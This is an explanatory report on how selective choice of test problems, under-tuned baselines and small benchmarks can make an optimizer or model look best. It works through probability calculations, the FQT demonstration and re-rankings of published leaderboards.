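# Benchmark cherry-picking and "rigging the lottery" in comparisons of optimization methods

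## What do "cherry-picking" and "rigging the lottery" mean when optimizers are compared?

Benchmark cherry-picking means reporting results on a selection of test problems that favors a method, whether or not anyone intended it. This is a concern wherever people test methods they invented. In machine learning, it applies to optimizers, the rules that adjust a neural network's parameters during training, because the inventor of a new optimizer usually also picks the problems used to compare it with older ones. "Rigging the lottery" is a broader accusation. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) uses the phrase for fields without an agreed standard, where researchers can fit the benchmarks and the whole experimental setup to their own method.

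### Training, tuning and scoring

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train one, an engineer chooses a loss function, which measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones, and then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer takes a random handful of training examples, a mini-batch, and calculates the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The optimizer turns this gradient into a change of the parameters. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, subtracts a multiple of it:

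$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient and $\gamma$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Adam, a popular alternative, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient ($m_t$) and one of its square ($v_t$), and combines them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

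Parameters whose gradients have been large therefore take relatively small steps. (The formula leaves out Adam's correction to both averages during the first steps.) AdamW adds weight decay, which separately shrinks the parameters towards zero. AdamW is the standard optimizer for language models, according to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone fixes before training starts. Adam also has $\varepsilon$ and two numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, that determine how far back its averages reach. Good values differ from problem to problem, so researchers tune them by training the network repeatedly with different settings and keeping the best run. The number of settings they may try is the tuning budget. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) gave each of fifteen optimizers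 budgets of 1, 25, 50 and 75 runs.

Tuning can make it unclear what counts as one optimizer. If $\varepsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v_t}$, the denominator in Adam's update is nearly constant, and Adam behaves almost like SGD with momentum, which steps along a running average of past gradients. Schmidt and colleagues therefore treat Adam with only its learning rate tuned and Adam with everything tuned as two different optimizers. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (Teja S, Mai and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters. An update rule combined with its hyperparameter distribution, learning-rate schedule and tuning procedure is often called a training algorithm.

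Networks are ultimately judged on data they did not train on, so researchers split their data into a training set for the optimizer, a validation set for choosing hyperparameters and a test set for the final score. They must still choose which measures to report. The loss is often a stand-in for what users care about, such as an image classifier's accuracy (the share of images it labels correctly), which gradient steps cannot improve directly. Schneider, Balles and Hennig (2019), who developed the *DeepOBS* software package for testing optimizers, recommend reporting training loss, test loss, training accuracy and test accuracy, since optimizers that do equally well on the training set can differ surprisingly on the test set.

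Results also vary by chance, because the parameters start at random values and every mini-batch is a random draw. The computer generates this randomness from a number called the random seed, and a new seed gives a slightly different result. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier with two AdamW configurations, using 20 seeds for each. Validation errors ranged from 22.4% to 23.0%, but the median errors of the two configurations differed by only 0.1 percentage points. If they had run each configuration once, they could easily have seen a gap several times too large, or one in the wrong direction.

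Careful studies account for this. *Benchmarking Optimizers for MLPs in Tabular Deep Learning* (2026) compared optimizers on 17 datasets and gave each the same tuning budget. It then retrained each optimizer's best configuration with ten seeds and counted a difference as a win only if it passed a statistical test, and otherwise as a tie.

### How authors test a new optimizer

A paper that proposes an optimizer typically explains the idea and sometimes proves that the method converges under simplifying assumptions. The authors then choose a few test problems. In neural-network training, each problem is a workload, which consists of a dataset, a model, a loss function and a target score. The authors also choose baselines, which are existing optimizers that the new one has to beat. They tune each optimizer to some degree and plot the loss against training time.

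Dahl and colleagues show two training runs whose error curves cross several times, so which run is "faster" depends on when one declares training finished. They also observe that abstracts of papers on optimizers tend to use phrases such as "frequently delivers faster convergence", where papers on new network designs would give a number.

Teja S and colleagues tabulated the experiments behind four well-known optimizers:

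| Optimizer | Data in the original paper | Tuning in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | artificial datasets, MNIST | four learning rates, several momentum schedules |
| Adagrad | ImageNet (as a ranking task), Reuters news, MNIST, census data | performance on a development set |
| Adam | IMDb film reviews, MNIST, CIFAR-10 | five learning rates, two values of $\beta_1$, three of $\beta_2$ |
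| AdamW | CIFAR-10, ImageNet shrunk to 32×32 pixels | twelve learning rates, ten strengths of weight decay |

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled pictures. No dataset appears in all four rows. Adagrad and AdamW were both tested on ImageNet, but in such different forms that their results can't be compared. The table shows how much the inventors of these methods had to decide for themselves, but nothing in it suggests bad faith.

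Schmidt and colleagues listed more than a hundred optimizers and found that, for most, the only empirical evaluation was in the original paper, so nobody else had checked those decisions. Dahl and colleagues call this a conflict of interest, since the people who propose the method also control the baselines. Schneider and colleagues, who develop optimizers themselves, admit that competing methods "invariably" get less care than an author's own. They add that readers can never be quite sure the author didn't favor the new method, perhaps by choosing "a convenient training problem".

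*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) shows how the choice of problem can favor one optimizer over another. It compared AdamW with Muon, a recent optimizer that has become AdamW's most prominent rival, on two small language models and two image classifiers. Muon handles a layer's weights as a matrix, while AdamW rescales each number separately. Given equal training data, Muon came out ahead in every main comparison. But Muon's steps are slow, and in the reference implementation the optimizer's own calculations took over half the training time. Given equal training time, Muon led on the image classifiers and AdamW led on the language models.

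Suppose, then, that one author publishes only the image results by the clock and another only the language results. Both papers would be accurate, and they would name different winners. (Neither would settle the matter for large language models, where the evidence collected in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* favours Muon.)

The natural safeguard is a neutral comparison, run by people who proposed none of the methods. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, also expect neutral authors to be about equally experienced with all the methods and to design the study rationally. They concede that outsiders can check this only in part, for instance by looking through the authors' earlier publications for signs that they favour one method.

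### The lottery, and the rigged lottery

Dehghani and colleagues claim that in fields with common benchmarks, a method's success depends on several things besides its quality. They call this dependence the benchmark lottery. One factor is whether the method suits the tasks that its field happens to treat as standard. For example, most of the tasks in GLUE, for years the obligatory test for language models, require matching two pieces of text. This favours some network designs over others for reasons that may have little to do with understanding language.

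A familiar benchmark stays in use because reviewers ask for results on it and authors learn to supply them. A method introduced later must also compete with methods that benefit from years of accumulated tricks, some of which may not work with the new method.

In this picture, the researcher's success depends on luck, and the same is true of optimizers. Dahl and colleagues remark that nobody should be surprised when Adam works well on network designs that people developed while training with Adam. A rival that would have done better on other designs loses because the designs in use were developed before it was invented.

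Dehghani and colleagues call rigging the "exact opposite" case, in which the field has no consensus on datasets or evaluation and researchers can "make their own luck" by finding a setup that fits the model. They write that a field might lack a standard because the problem is young, nobody has made the effort to unify the evaluation, or a proper evaluation costs too much. Another cause they name is that researchers prefer to show what their method is good at and leave out failed experiments to avoid bad reviews.

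The two problems need different remedies. Adding more benchmarks of the accepted kind would not help a method that suits none of them, while a shared standard, even an imperfect one, removes some freedom from an author who would otherwise choose everything.

Their two examples of rigging were recommender systems and Atari games, so applying the phrase to optimizers extends it. The phrase fit optimizers well in 2019, when Schneider and colleagues reviewed eight optimizer papers and found no common standard beyond frequent use of MNIST. It fits less well now because optimizers also have benchmark suites, which are fixed sets of problems with fixed rules, though authors can still ignore them.

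Complaints have continued. According to *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, existing comparisons differ so much in architecture, data, tuning and implementation that a new method may merely benefit from "a favorable experimental setup". In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026), Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues find weak baselines, limited testing across tasks and obscured tuning in much of the literature on new optimizers.

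Those lists also show that rigging is the broader category. "Cherry-picking" refers only to the choice of problems, while rigging also includes under-tuning the baseline or picking the measure on which the new method does best.

(The phrase has a double: Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, present a method for training sparse neural networks, with a title that plays on the unrelated "lottery ticket hypothesis".)

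### Deliberate, unnoticed and practical selection

A paper may report four out of twenty possible test problems for very different reasons, and it looks much the same in each case.

In deliberate selection, researchers run their method on many problems and publish only the ones where it wins. Few people who study benchmarking think this is what usually happens. Nießl and colleagues are convinced that very few researchers mean to cheat.

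Unnoticed selection probably accounts for more cherry-picking than deliberate selection does, though it is hard to count. Researchers try their method on a problem, it fails, and they blame a bug or an unsuitable problem and move on. By the time they write the paper, they no longer think of that problem as part of the project, so they leave it out without meaning to hide anything. Nießl and colleagues quote the line that "even an honest person is a master of self-deception", and expect some of this bias even in studies that are meant to be neutral.

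A comparison can also become biased before the method exists. Dahl and colleagues imagine a researcher who tries a thousand ideas on a few workloads and keeps the one that works "without much tuning". Choosing among the thousand was itself tuning, so testing the method on those same workloads favors it. Dahl and colleagues are not very concerned about this as long as the method also works on new workloads. That is reasonable, but someone has to run those tests.

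Practical selection has a reason that authors can state, most often limited computing time. In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), who maintain a large public collection of datasets for classifying time series, praise one paper for explaining why it used 17 of the collection's datasets. Those datasets had few cases, and the paper's algorithm was slow. Dau and colleagues are less accepting of limited space as a reason, since one scatter plot can summarise any number of datasets.

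A subset of problems chosen for a good reason can still be unrepresentative. Problems that take little compute are mostly small, and a method may do better on small problems than on large ones. Written selection criteria also leave some freedom. Nießl and colleagues discuss a study that compared 13 methods for predicting patients' survival on 18 cancer datasets, chosen by explicit rules about sample size and data types. It would have been just as defensible to drop every dataset with few deaths, or to keep only those.

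Readers of a paper will find it hard to tell the three apart. Dau and colleagues quote several papers that use only part of their archive without explaining why, but they accuse nobody, because the researchers may have chosen on "some unstated whim" unrelated to accuracy. Nießl and colleagues suspect that researchers often make design choices after seeing the results, and note that readers cannot check.

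This is presumably why some definitions leave motive out. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) first defines cherry-picking as a "deliberate or random process" that leaves a study with a few datasets, which may poorly represent the wider range. Later it defines the term more narrowly, as selectively presenting data that supports a desired conclusion. Its example is someone who has five forecasting models and ten datasets and reports only the datasets on which a preferred model does best.

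The two definitions give different answers in real cases. An author who picks four datasets at random and happens to get ones on which the new method does badly has cherry-picked under the broad definition. That seems wrong, since the selection doesn't make the new method look better. An author who honestly forgot the failures may not have cherry-picked under the narrow definition, if "desired conclusion" implies a purpose, although the reader is misled just as badly. Requiring that the selection make the new method look better, whatever the author's intent, handles both cases. It also lets a third party study cherry-picking without knowing that intent, by running all the methods on all the problems and checking which subsets would have changed the winner.

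## How can the choice of test problems make an ordinary method look like the best?

Suppose that a new optimizer is exactly as good as its baseline. On each of 20 test problems one of the two comes out ahead, and chance alone decides which, like a coin flip. The author of the new optimizer runs all 20 problems and publishes five, all of them wins. This works whenever the optimizer has won at least five of the 20, so it fails only if the optimizer has won four or fewer. The 20 flips can fall in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, equally likely ways, and $\binom{20}{k}$ of these contain exactly $k$ wins. The chance of at least five wins is therefore

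$$1-\frac{\binom{20}{0}+\binom{20}{1}+\binom{20}{2}+\binom{20}{3}+\binom{20}{4}}{2^{20}} = 1-\frac{6{,}196}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.994$$

The author can report "5 wins out of 5" 99.4% of the time.

A reader who sees only the five published results will instead use a sign test, which counts how many problems each method won and gives the probability that two equally good methods would produce a split at least that lopsided. For five wins out of five, the one-sided probability, which counts only splits in the new method's favour, is $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, or about 3%. Researchers usually treat anything below 5% as evidence of a real difference, so the reader will think luck is an unlikely explanation, even though in this case the result is entirely due to luck.

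Both calculations are correct. The reader's 3% is the chance that the new method wins on all of five particular problems, and the 99.4% is the chance that it wins on at least five of the twenty. Twenty problems contain 15,504 different sets of five. If the new method wins on ten problems, the expected number, 252 of those sets consist entirely of wins.

If the author names the five problems before running anything, the chance of winning all five drops from 99.4% to 3%, even though the methods and the number of published results stay the same. The reader's calculation is then correct. The author could also publish all 20 results. The new method would then win between 6 and 14 problems about 96% of the time, and it would need 15 wins to be significant at the 5% level.

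Selection can rescue a method that is worse than its baseline, too:

| Chance that the new method wins any one problem | Chance that the author can find 5 wins among 20 problems | Chance of 5 wins out of 5 on problems fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% | 3.1% |
| 40% | 94.9% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 76.2% | 0.24% |
| 25% | 58.5% | 0.10% |
| 20% | 37.0% | 0.03% |

A method that loses three problems out of four still gives its author a better than even chance of a perfect record.

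An author who tries problems one at a time, sets aside the failures and stops at the fifth win will need ten problems on average, rather than all 20, if the methods are equally good. That is a normal amount of experimenting for a paper, and an author who blames each failure on a bug may never notice that they are selecting problems.

Many real test problems resemble each other, so a method's results on them are not independent coin flips. Suppose the 20 problems come in five families of four, and a method wins or loses each whole family with equal probability. The author then needs to win at least two families to have five winning problems to report, and the chance of that is 81%. Similar problems therefore make cherry-picking a little harder. They also make five wins out of five less impressive when the problems were not cherry-picked, because the five wins may amount to only two independent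 ones.

### Throwing away a quarter of the data

Dau and colleagues demonstrated the effect on real data, with a method that is plainly worse than its baseline. Their archive held 85 datasets at the time. Each one contains time series, which are sequences of measurements such as the electrical signal of a heartbeat, and every series has a label. A classifier has to predict the labels of series it hasn't seen. The baseline gives each new series the label of the most similar series in the training set, and it measures similarity by Euclidean distance:

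$$d(A,B)=\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the $i$-th values of the two series.

Dau and colleagues then wrote a passage from an imaginary paper that introduces a "novel" distance measure called FQT. Its imaginary authors compare FQT with Euclidean distance on 20 datasets from the archive, and FQT has the lower error rate on every one. These are five of the 20 rows:

| Dataset | Error with Euclidean distance | Error with FQT | Reduction |
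|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 6.2% | 5.4% | 0.8 points |
| ECG200 | 12.0% | 11.0% | 1.0 points |
| Trace | 24.0% | 21.0% | 3.0 points |
| Herring | 48.4% | 42.2% | 6.2 points |
| CBF | 14.8% | 8.0% | 6.8 points |

The imaginary authors seem careful. They use the archive's own training and test split and the same classifier for both distances, so only the distance measure can explain the improvement. They admit that some gains are small and point to three datasets with gains of five points or more. They add that FQT is a metric in the mathematical sense, which makes a large collection easier to search.

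First Quarter Truncation (FQT) is the Euclidean distance computed after discarding the first 25% of every series. It takes one line of code.

Dau and colleagues also ran FQT on all 85 datasets. If a win means reducing the error rate by at least one percentage point, it won on 19 and lost or drew on 66. The losses were generally bigger than the wins. On the MedicalImages dataset the error rate rose by 23 points, while all 20 published improvements total only 53.5 points.

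The imaginary paper reports 20 wins, while the full comparison has 19, because the paper counts Strawberry as a win even though the improvement there, 0.8 points, falls short of the one-point rule. The published list therefore contains every dataset on which FQT won, plus Strawberry.

Dau and colleagues really ran the experiments, every printed number was true, and anyone can repeat the work. Even the boast that FQT "wins on all data sets that we consider" is accurate, because it covers only the datasets they considered. The error comes when a reader takes those 20 datasets as representative of the other 65. A sign test would make that error worse, since two equally good methods would produce 20 wins out of 20 less than once in a million attempts. An author who drew five of the 85 datasets blindly would get five wins about once in 2,800 draws, but one who looked at the results first could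 choose from 11,628 sets of five on which FQT always wins.

Dau and colleagues anticipate the objection that no reviewer would accept FQT, since a full paper would have to explain the measure and readers would find it crude. They reply that many algorithms share its pattern of being "a lot worse on most, a little better on a few", and that authors could make many of these sound like plausible contributions. This seems especially true of optimizers. Discarding a quarter of the data is obviously a bad idea, but few people could tell from a new update rule whether it will train networks well.

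The demonstration shows what selection could do, and it is no evidence that any real author did it.

### How many methods could come first?

FQT is one method with one flattering selection. To find out how common such selections are, a third party can take a complete table of results, with every method on every problem, and apply a subset test. The test ranks all the methods on every possible subset of $n$ problems and then asks what share of the methods comes first on at least one subset. In symbols, if $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of methods, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of problems and $R(m,S)$ the rank of method $m$ on the subset $S$, the share is

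$$\text{share}(n)=\frac{\bigl|\{m\in\mathcal{M}: R(m,S)=1 \text{ for some } S\subseteq\mathcal{D} \text{ with } |S|=n\}\bigr|}{|\mathcal{M}|}$$

When $n$ equals the total number of problems, only one method can come first, barring ties. The further the share of methods that can come first rises above that minimum, the more the choice of problems can affect which method comes first. Counting the methods that can finish in the top three gives a looser version of the test.

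Roque and colleagues ran this test on 13 forecasting models, which predict the next values of a time series from its past. Six were neural networks and seven were classical statistical methods, including one that repeats the value from the same point in the previous seasonal cycle. They ranked the models by a percentage error on 13 datasets (their list has 14 rows) covering areas such as tourism, road traffic and retail sales. They report that papers in this field typically use three to six datasets.

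Their percentages are easier to judge as numbers of models:

| Datasets in the subset | Models that can come first | Models that can reach the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% (7 of 13) | 92% (12 of 13) |
| 4 | 46% (6 of 13) | 77% (10 of 13) |
| 6 | not stated in the text | 77% (10 of 13) |
| all | 8% (1 of 13) | 23% (3 of 13) |

Six research groups could each choose four datasets on which their own model was the best of the 13, though only one of those six models is the best on the whole collection.

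Roque and colleagues also claim that going from three datasets to six reduces the risk of wrongly identifying a model as the best by about 40%. Going from seven models to four would be a 43% cut, while going from seven to five would be a 29% cut. So the claim probably rests on three models out of 13, and one model more or less would change it a lot.

"Risk" is also a misleading word because the subset test counts the models for which a flattering selection exists. With 13 datasets, there are 715 ways to choose four, and a model counts in full even if it comes first on just one of those selections. The count is not the probability that an author who selects datasets honestly names the wrong winner, which would depend on how often each subset produces each winner. It also doesn't measure how many authors look for flattering subsets. Extra datasets help less when the test counts models that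 can reach the top three. That count falls from 12 models to 10, and it is no lower with six datasets than with four.

Picking datasets after the fact favours erratic methods, because a method that sometimes does very well gives its author good results to choose from, even if it often does badly. Across single datasets, the neural networks TCN and Informer ranked anywhere from first to last. An author could make Informer look best by selecting up to five datasets, and TCN by selecting up to six. ETS, a classical method, was much steadier. It tied with the neural network NHITS for the best median rank, although it came twelfth on one dataset.

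### Re-ranking four older leaderboards

In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues re-ranked the entries on four established benchmarks. The models are now out of date, but the calculations show that a shared benchmark alone does not settle which method is best, because someone also chose its tasks.

Dehghani and colleagues ranked some 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, by averaging each model's scores over different combinations of the tasks. The 70 possible combinations of four tasks produced six different winners. For the top three or top five places, almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed.

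Roque and colleagues also found six winners for selections of four datasets. That was 46% of their models, but it is 11% here because the pool is four times as large. The percentages from a subset test thus depend heavily on which methods are compared. Adding a few methods that have no chance of winning lowers the share, while adding several near-copies of the leading method can raise it.

The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) has 19 image tasks in three categories: ordinary photographs, specialised images such as medical scans and satellite pictures, and "structured" tasks such as judging how far away an object is. When Dehghani and colleagues compared 32 models on it, a different model came first in each category.

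To measure how far two rankings agree, they used Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of models, checks whether both rankings put the two in the same order, and computes

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite rankings. At 0.6, the rankings agree on 80% of the pairs. Dehghani and colleagues compared the ranking on each single task with the ranking on the whole benchmark. They did the same for RL Unplugged, a benchmark on which programs learn to act from recorded data alone. It includes 46 Atari games and nine simulated control tasks.

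| Benchmark | Models | Tasks | Average $\tau$ between one task and the whole | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | about 55 | 8 | 0.65 | 82% |
| VTAB | 32 | 19 | 0.60 | 80% |
| RL Unplugged, Atari | 7 | 46 | 0.49 | 75% |
| RL Unplugged, control | 7 | 9 | 0.54 | 77% |

A single task usually ranks two models in the same order as the full benchmark, but it ranks one pair in four or five differently. On VTAB, scores on a few tasks were negatively correlated with the overall score.

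Long Range Arena tests language-model designs that are meant to process long inputs efficiently. Dehghani and colleagues ranked eleven of these designs on different combinations of five tasks. BigBird had the best overall score but did not come first on any single task. It lost first place in two of the four cases they list where one task is left out. The standard transformer won without the task of tracing paths in an image, and Sparse Transformer won without the task on nested lists of numbers. Across all the combinations they list, seven of the eleven designs came first at least once.

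Testing on two problems instead of one can increase the number of methods that an author could present as the best. On VTAB, the 19 single tasks had 12 different winners, and the 171 pairs of tasks had 20. On Long Range Arena, the five single tasks had four winners, and the ten pairs had six. Pairs outnumber single tasks, and a model that leads on neither task can have the best average over the two. Linformer, for example, won the combination of the list task and the path task without winning either one. The number of possible winners must eventually fall as more tasks are added, since the full benchmark has only one.

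Choosing favorable tasks can help a weak model only to a limited extent. Of the ten SuperGLUE models that Dehghani and colleagues examined more closely, three never reached the top five in any combination of tasks they printed. They conclude that benchmark suites are fairly good at weeding out designs that do badly on most tasks. They also counted the model with the highest average as the winner, however small its lead, so a second training run might have reversed some of the changes at the top.

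### Smaller and more respectable choices

None of the calculations so far accounted for whether a selection of test problems would look reasonable to a reviewer. Later studies have found that ordinary-looking changes to the selection can be enough to make a method look like the best.

Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tuned five leading models for long-term forecasting and tested them on 14 datasets, training more than 3,500 networks. Among the four models they compared in detail, iTransformer had a clear lead, with an average squared error of 0.57 against 0.71, 0.74 and 0.80 for the others. When they removed one dataset, MotorImagery, the four errors became 0.48, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51.

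Errors on MotorImagery were much larger than on the other datasets, at 1.69 for iTransformer and more than 3.6 for its rivals. Averaged over all 14 datasets, that gap of about two becomes 0.14, which is iTransformer's entire lead over the runner-up. When Brigato and colleagues averaged ranks instead of errors, iTransformer tied with two other models.

They also left out each of four forecast horizons in turn, using six datasets. A forecast horizon is the number of steps ahead that a model has to predict. The four comparisons had three different winners. One was DLinear, a simple linear model that the field uses as a baseline. DLinear came first when the 336-step horizon was left out and last of four in the other three comparisons. A paper that left out only that horizon would not look suspicious, but it would make the simplest model in the group look like the best. The other margins were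 tiny, such as 0.435 against 0.437.

Brigato and colleagues then built iPatch, a model that combines parts of two existing ones. On all 14 datasets, it had the best average rank of six models and the second-best average error. A statistical test across all the models and datasets found no reliable difference among the six, although by the customs of the field iPatch could almost have been presented as the new best model. So a model can look like the best even if its authors leave nothing out, because one of several nearly equal models has to come first. The final version of this work, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato et al., 2026), covers eight models and about 5,000 trained networks and reaches the same conclusion about small changes to the setup.

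Nießl and colleagues used subsets of datasets that an author could easily justify. They reanalyzed the survival study, which compared 13 methods on 18 cancer datasets, and split the datasets in half in four ways, for instance by the number of patients. The eight halves and the full collection gave nine choices of datasets. They combined these with different accuracy measures, treatments of failed runs and ways of averaging to get 288 versions of the study.

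Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one version, and four more came second. The remaining method, Kaplan–Meier, reached third place even though it ignores all differences between patients. Ten methods also came last or next to last at least once. Several choices contributed to these figures, but the datasets and the accuracy measure mattered most. Opposite halves of the collection, such as large and small studies, tended to give the most different rankings, and the full collection fell in between.

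Trying all 288 versions would amount to cheating, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a more believable researcher, who changes one choice at a time and keeps whatever helps the favoured method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank from any of the 288 versions this way, and 11 needed no more than two changes. When the researcher began with the datasets, many methods needed no further change. The simulation used a neutral study, whose results Nießl and colleagues do not dispute.

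A paper's result may depend on its choice of benchmark even when it uses a complete, well-known set of problems. In black-box optimization, an algorithm looks for the lowest point of a function by evaluating it, without seeing its formula. *SELECTOR* (2022) found that the winner of a statistical comparison of such algorithms can change when researchers switch from one established benchmark set to another. Macià, Bernadó-Mansilla and colleagues had warned in *Learner excellence biased by data set selection* (2013) that classification researchers were often unaware of how much their choice of datasets influenced their results.

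### Subsets that nobody chose to flatter a method

The subset test searches for the most flattering selection available. It does not show how misleading a typical small selection is when the problems are chosen without seeing the results.

*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) started with 190 variables to forecast and drew 20 random subsets of each size (10, 20, 30 and so on). For subsets of 10 to 40 variables, about the size of most earlier benchmarks of this type, each model's error varied so much between subsets that the ranges for different models overlapped heavily, and the apparent order of the models could change substantially with the subset drawn. With more variables, the ranges narrowed and the order became more stable.

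Part of that settling is automatic, because all the subsets come from the same 190 variables. Large subsets share most of their contents, and at 190 they are identical. The curves therefore can't show that 190 variables are enough, since a second collection of 190 might rank the models differently. This overlap has little effect on the result for small subsets. That result means an author can get a misleading ranking just by using a small benchmark, without any cherry-picking.

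Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) report more reassuring results in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*. They used complete tables of results from three fields: 35 methods on 112 datasets for time-series classification, 31 models on 57 language tasks, and nine recommender systems on 30 datasets. They repeatedly drew small random subsets of the datasets or tasks and compared the resulting rankings with the full-table ranking using Spearman's correlation, where 1 also means the same order. Averaged over subset sizes from 2 to 20, the correlation was about 0.92 for time-series classification, 0.93 for language and 0.83 for recommender systems.

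They then tried to do better than chance by choosing datasets that differ from each other as much as possible, based only on the data and not on the methods' results. In time-series classification, the best such procedure reached a correlation of 0.95 with only five datasets. This approach also helped on the language tasks, but for recommender systems it was hardly better than a random draw. To reach a correlation of 0.9 even in an unlucky draw, a typical procedure needs 11 or 12 datasets for time-series classification and the language tasks, and no procedure managed it with 20 or fewer for recommender systems.

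The time-series datasets come from the family of archives that Dau and colleagues used for First Quarter Truncation. Five datasets chosen by someone who has not seen the results can reproduce the order of 35 methods almost perfectly, while twenty chosen by someone who has seen them can make a useless method look excellent. As in the coin-flip calculation, the size of the selection matters less than whether the results influenced it.

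However, a high correlation for the whole ranking doesn't guarantee the right winner. Gusev and Zaytsev also report the mean reciprocal rank, which is usually computed by scoring a subset 1 if the full benchmark's winner also wins there, one half if it comes second, one third if third, and so on. For random subsets it averaged only about 0.63 in time-series classification and 0.64 on the language tasks. Weak methods stay near the bottom of almost any subset, which keeps the correlation high, while the best few change places. A paper that proposes a new optimizer usually claims a small lead over strong rivals, and small sets of problems are least reliable for ranking those top methods.

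## Why does the best optimizer differ from one training problem to another?

Cherry-picking works because the best optimizer differs from one problem to the next. If one optimizer trained every network fastest, no selection of workloads would make a rival look faster. The winner changes mostly because of practical details of training. People often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, a true mathematical result about all possible problems, but it explains less about neural networks than its name suggests.

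### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the theorem in 1997. They considered a finite set $X$ of candidate solutions and a finite set $Y$ of possible scores. A problem is a function $f$ that gives every candidate a score. A search method picks a candidate, observes its score, uses everything observed so far to pick another, and never picks the same candidate twice. After $m$ picks it has produced a list of $m$ scores, $d_m$. For any two search methods $a_1$ and $a_2$, and for any list $d_m$,

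$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Each sum counts every possible function from $X$ to $Y$ once, and $P(d_m \mid f, m, a)$ is the probability that method $a$ produces the list of scores $d_m$ on the problem $f$. Averaged over all problems, every method is equally likely to produce any given list. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores, such as the best score found so far, therefore has the same average for every method, including random picking.

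In a small example, two engineers are looking for a learning rate that keeps training stable, and they have three candidates: small, medium and large. Engineer A tries them in that order, and engineer B starts with the large one and works down. Each candidate is either stable (S) or unstable (U), so there are eight possible problems.

| Small, medium, large | Tries A needs | Tries B needs |
|---|---|---|
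| S, S, S | 1 | 1 |
| S, S, U | 1 | 2 |
| S, U, S | 1 | 1 |
| S, U, U | 1 | 3 |
| U, S, S | 2 | 1 |
| U, S, U | 2 | 2 |
| U, U, S | 3 | 1 |
| U, U, U | never succeeds | never succeeds |

Each engineer succeeds on the first try on four problems, on the second try on two and on the third try on one, and fails on one. Yet each beats the other on two problems, so A could publish only the second and fourth rows, and B only the fifth and seventh.

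Trying the candidates in a cleverer order wouldn't help. Whichever one an engineer tries first is stable in four of the eight problems. In the four where it is unstable, each of the other two candidates is stable in two. Because every combination counts once, no method can use the results so far to predict the remaining ones.

On real problems, however, a network that trains stably at a large learning rate will usually train stably at a smaller one too. If that always held, only four of the eight problems could occur: (S, S, S), (S, S, U), (S, U, U) and (U, U, U). A would be faster than B on two of these and never slower, so a paper could not report a problem that favors B.

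The theorem averages over all functions, nearly all of which look like random noise, where one candidate's score doesn't help predict its neighbors' scores. It therefore doesn't imply that all optimizers are equally good in practice, or even that every optimizer wins on some real problem. The loss of a neural network is mostly smooth, so the gradient at one point predicts how the loss will change nearby, and every optimizer in this report uses that. The theorem also counts the candidates tried, ignores computing time, and has no bearing on how well a trained network handles new data. Explaining why the best optimizer differs from one neural network to another requires looking at the networks themselves.

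### Small changes to the model

Changing one detail of a network can reverse a comparison between optimizers. Dahl and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with AdamW and with SGD using Nesterov momentum, a variant of ordinary momentum. They tried a range of learning rates for each and kept the best. Then they changed the stride (the number of pixels a filter moves between applications) in the network's final block from two to one and repeated the comparison.

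| Training method | Test error, standard network | Test error, changed stride |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov | 3.76% | 7.26% |
| AdamW | 4.07% | 4.20% |
| Nesterov with warmup | 3.80% | 3.78% |

Nesterov wins on the standard network but loses badly on the one with the altered stride, because training there is unstable at the start. Dahl and colleagues measured the largest curvature of the loss (how sharply it bends in the direction where it bends most) and found that the new stride raised it from 32 to 1,052.

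A short calculation shows why curvature matters. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the loss near a minimum is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$ and its gradient is $\lambda\theta$. A step of plain SGD then gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\lambda\theta_t = (1-\gamma\lambda)\,\theta_t$$

If the learning rate $\gamma$ times the curvature $\lambda$ is greater than 2, the step overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it started. The largest stable learning rate is about 0.06 at a curvature of 32 and about 0.002 at 1,052. These are only rough estimates, because momentum changes the exact limit and curvature changes during training. AdamW probably avoids this problem because it divides each step by the size of recent gradients, so a steep loss doesn't produce a huge step.

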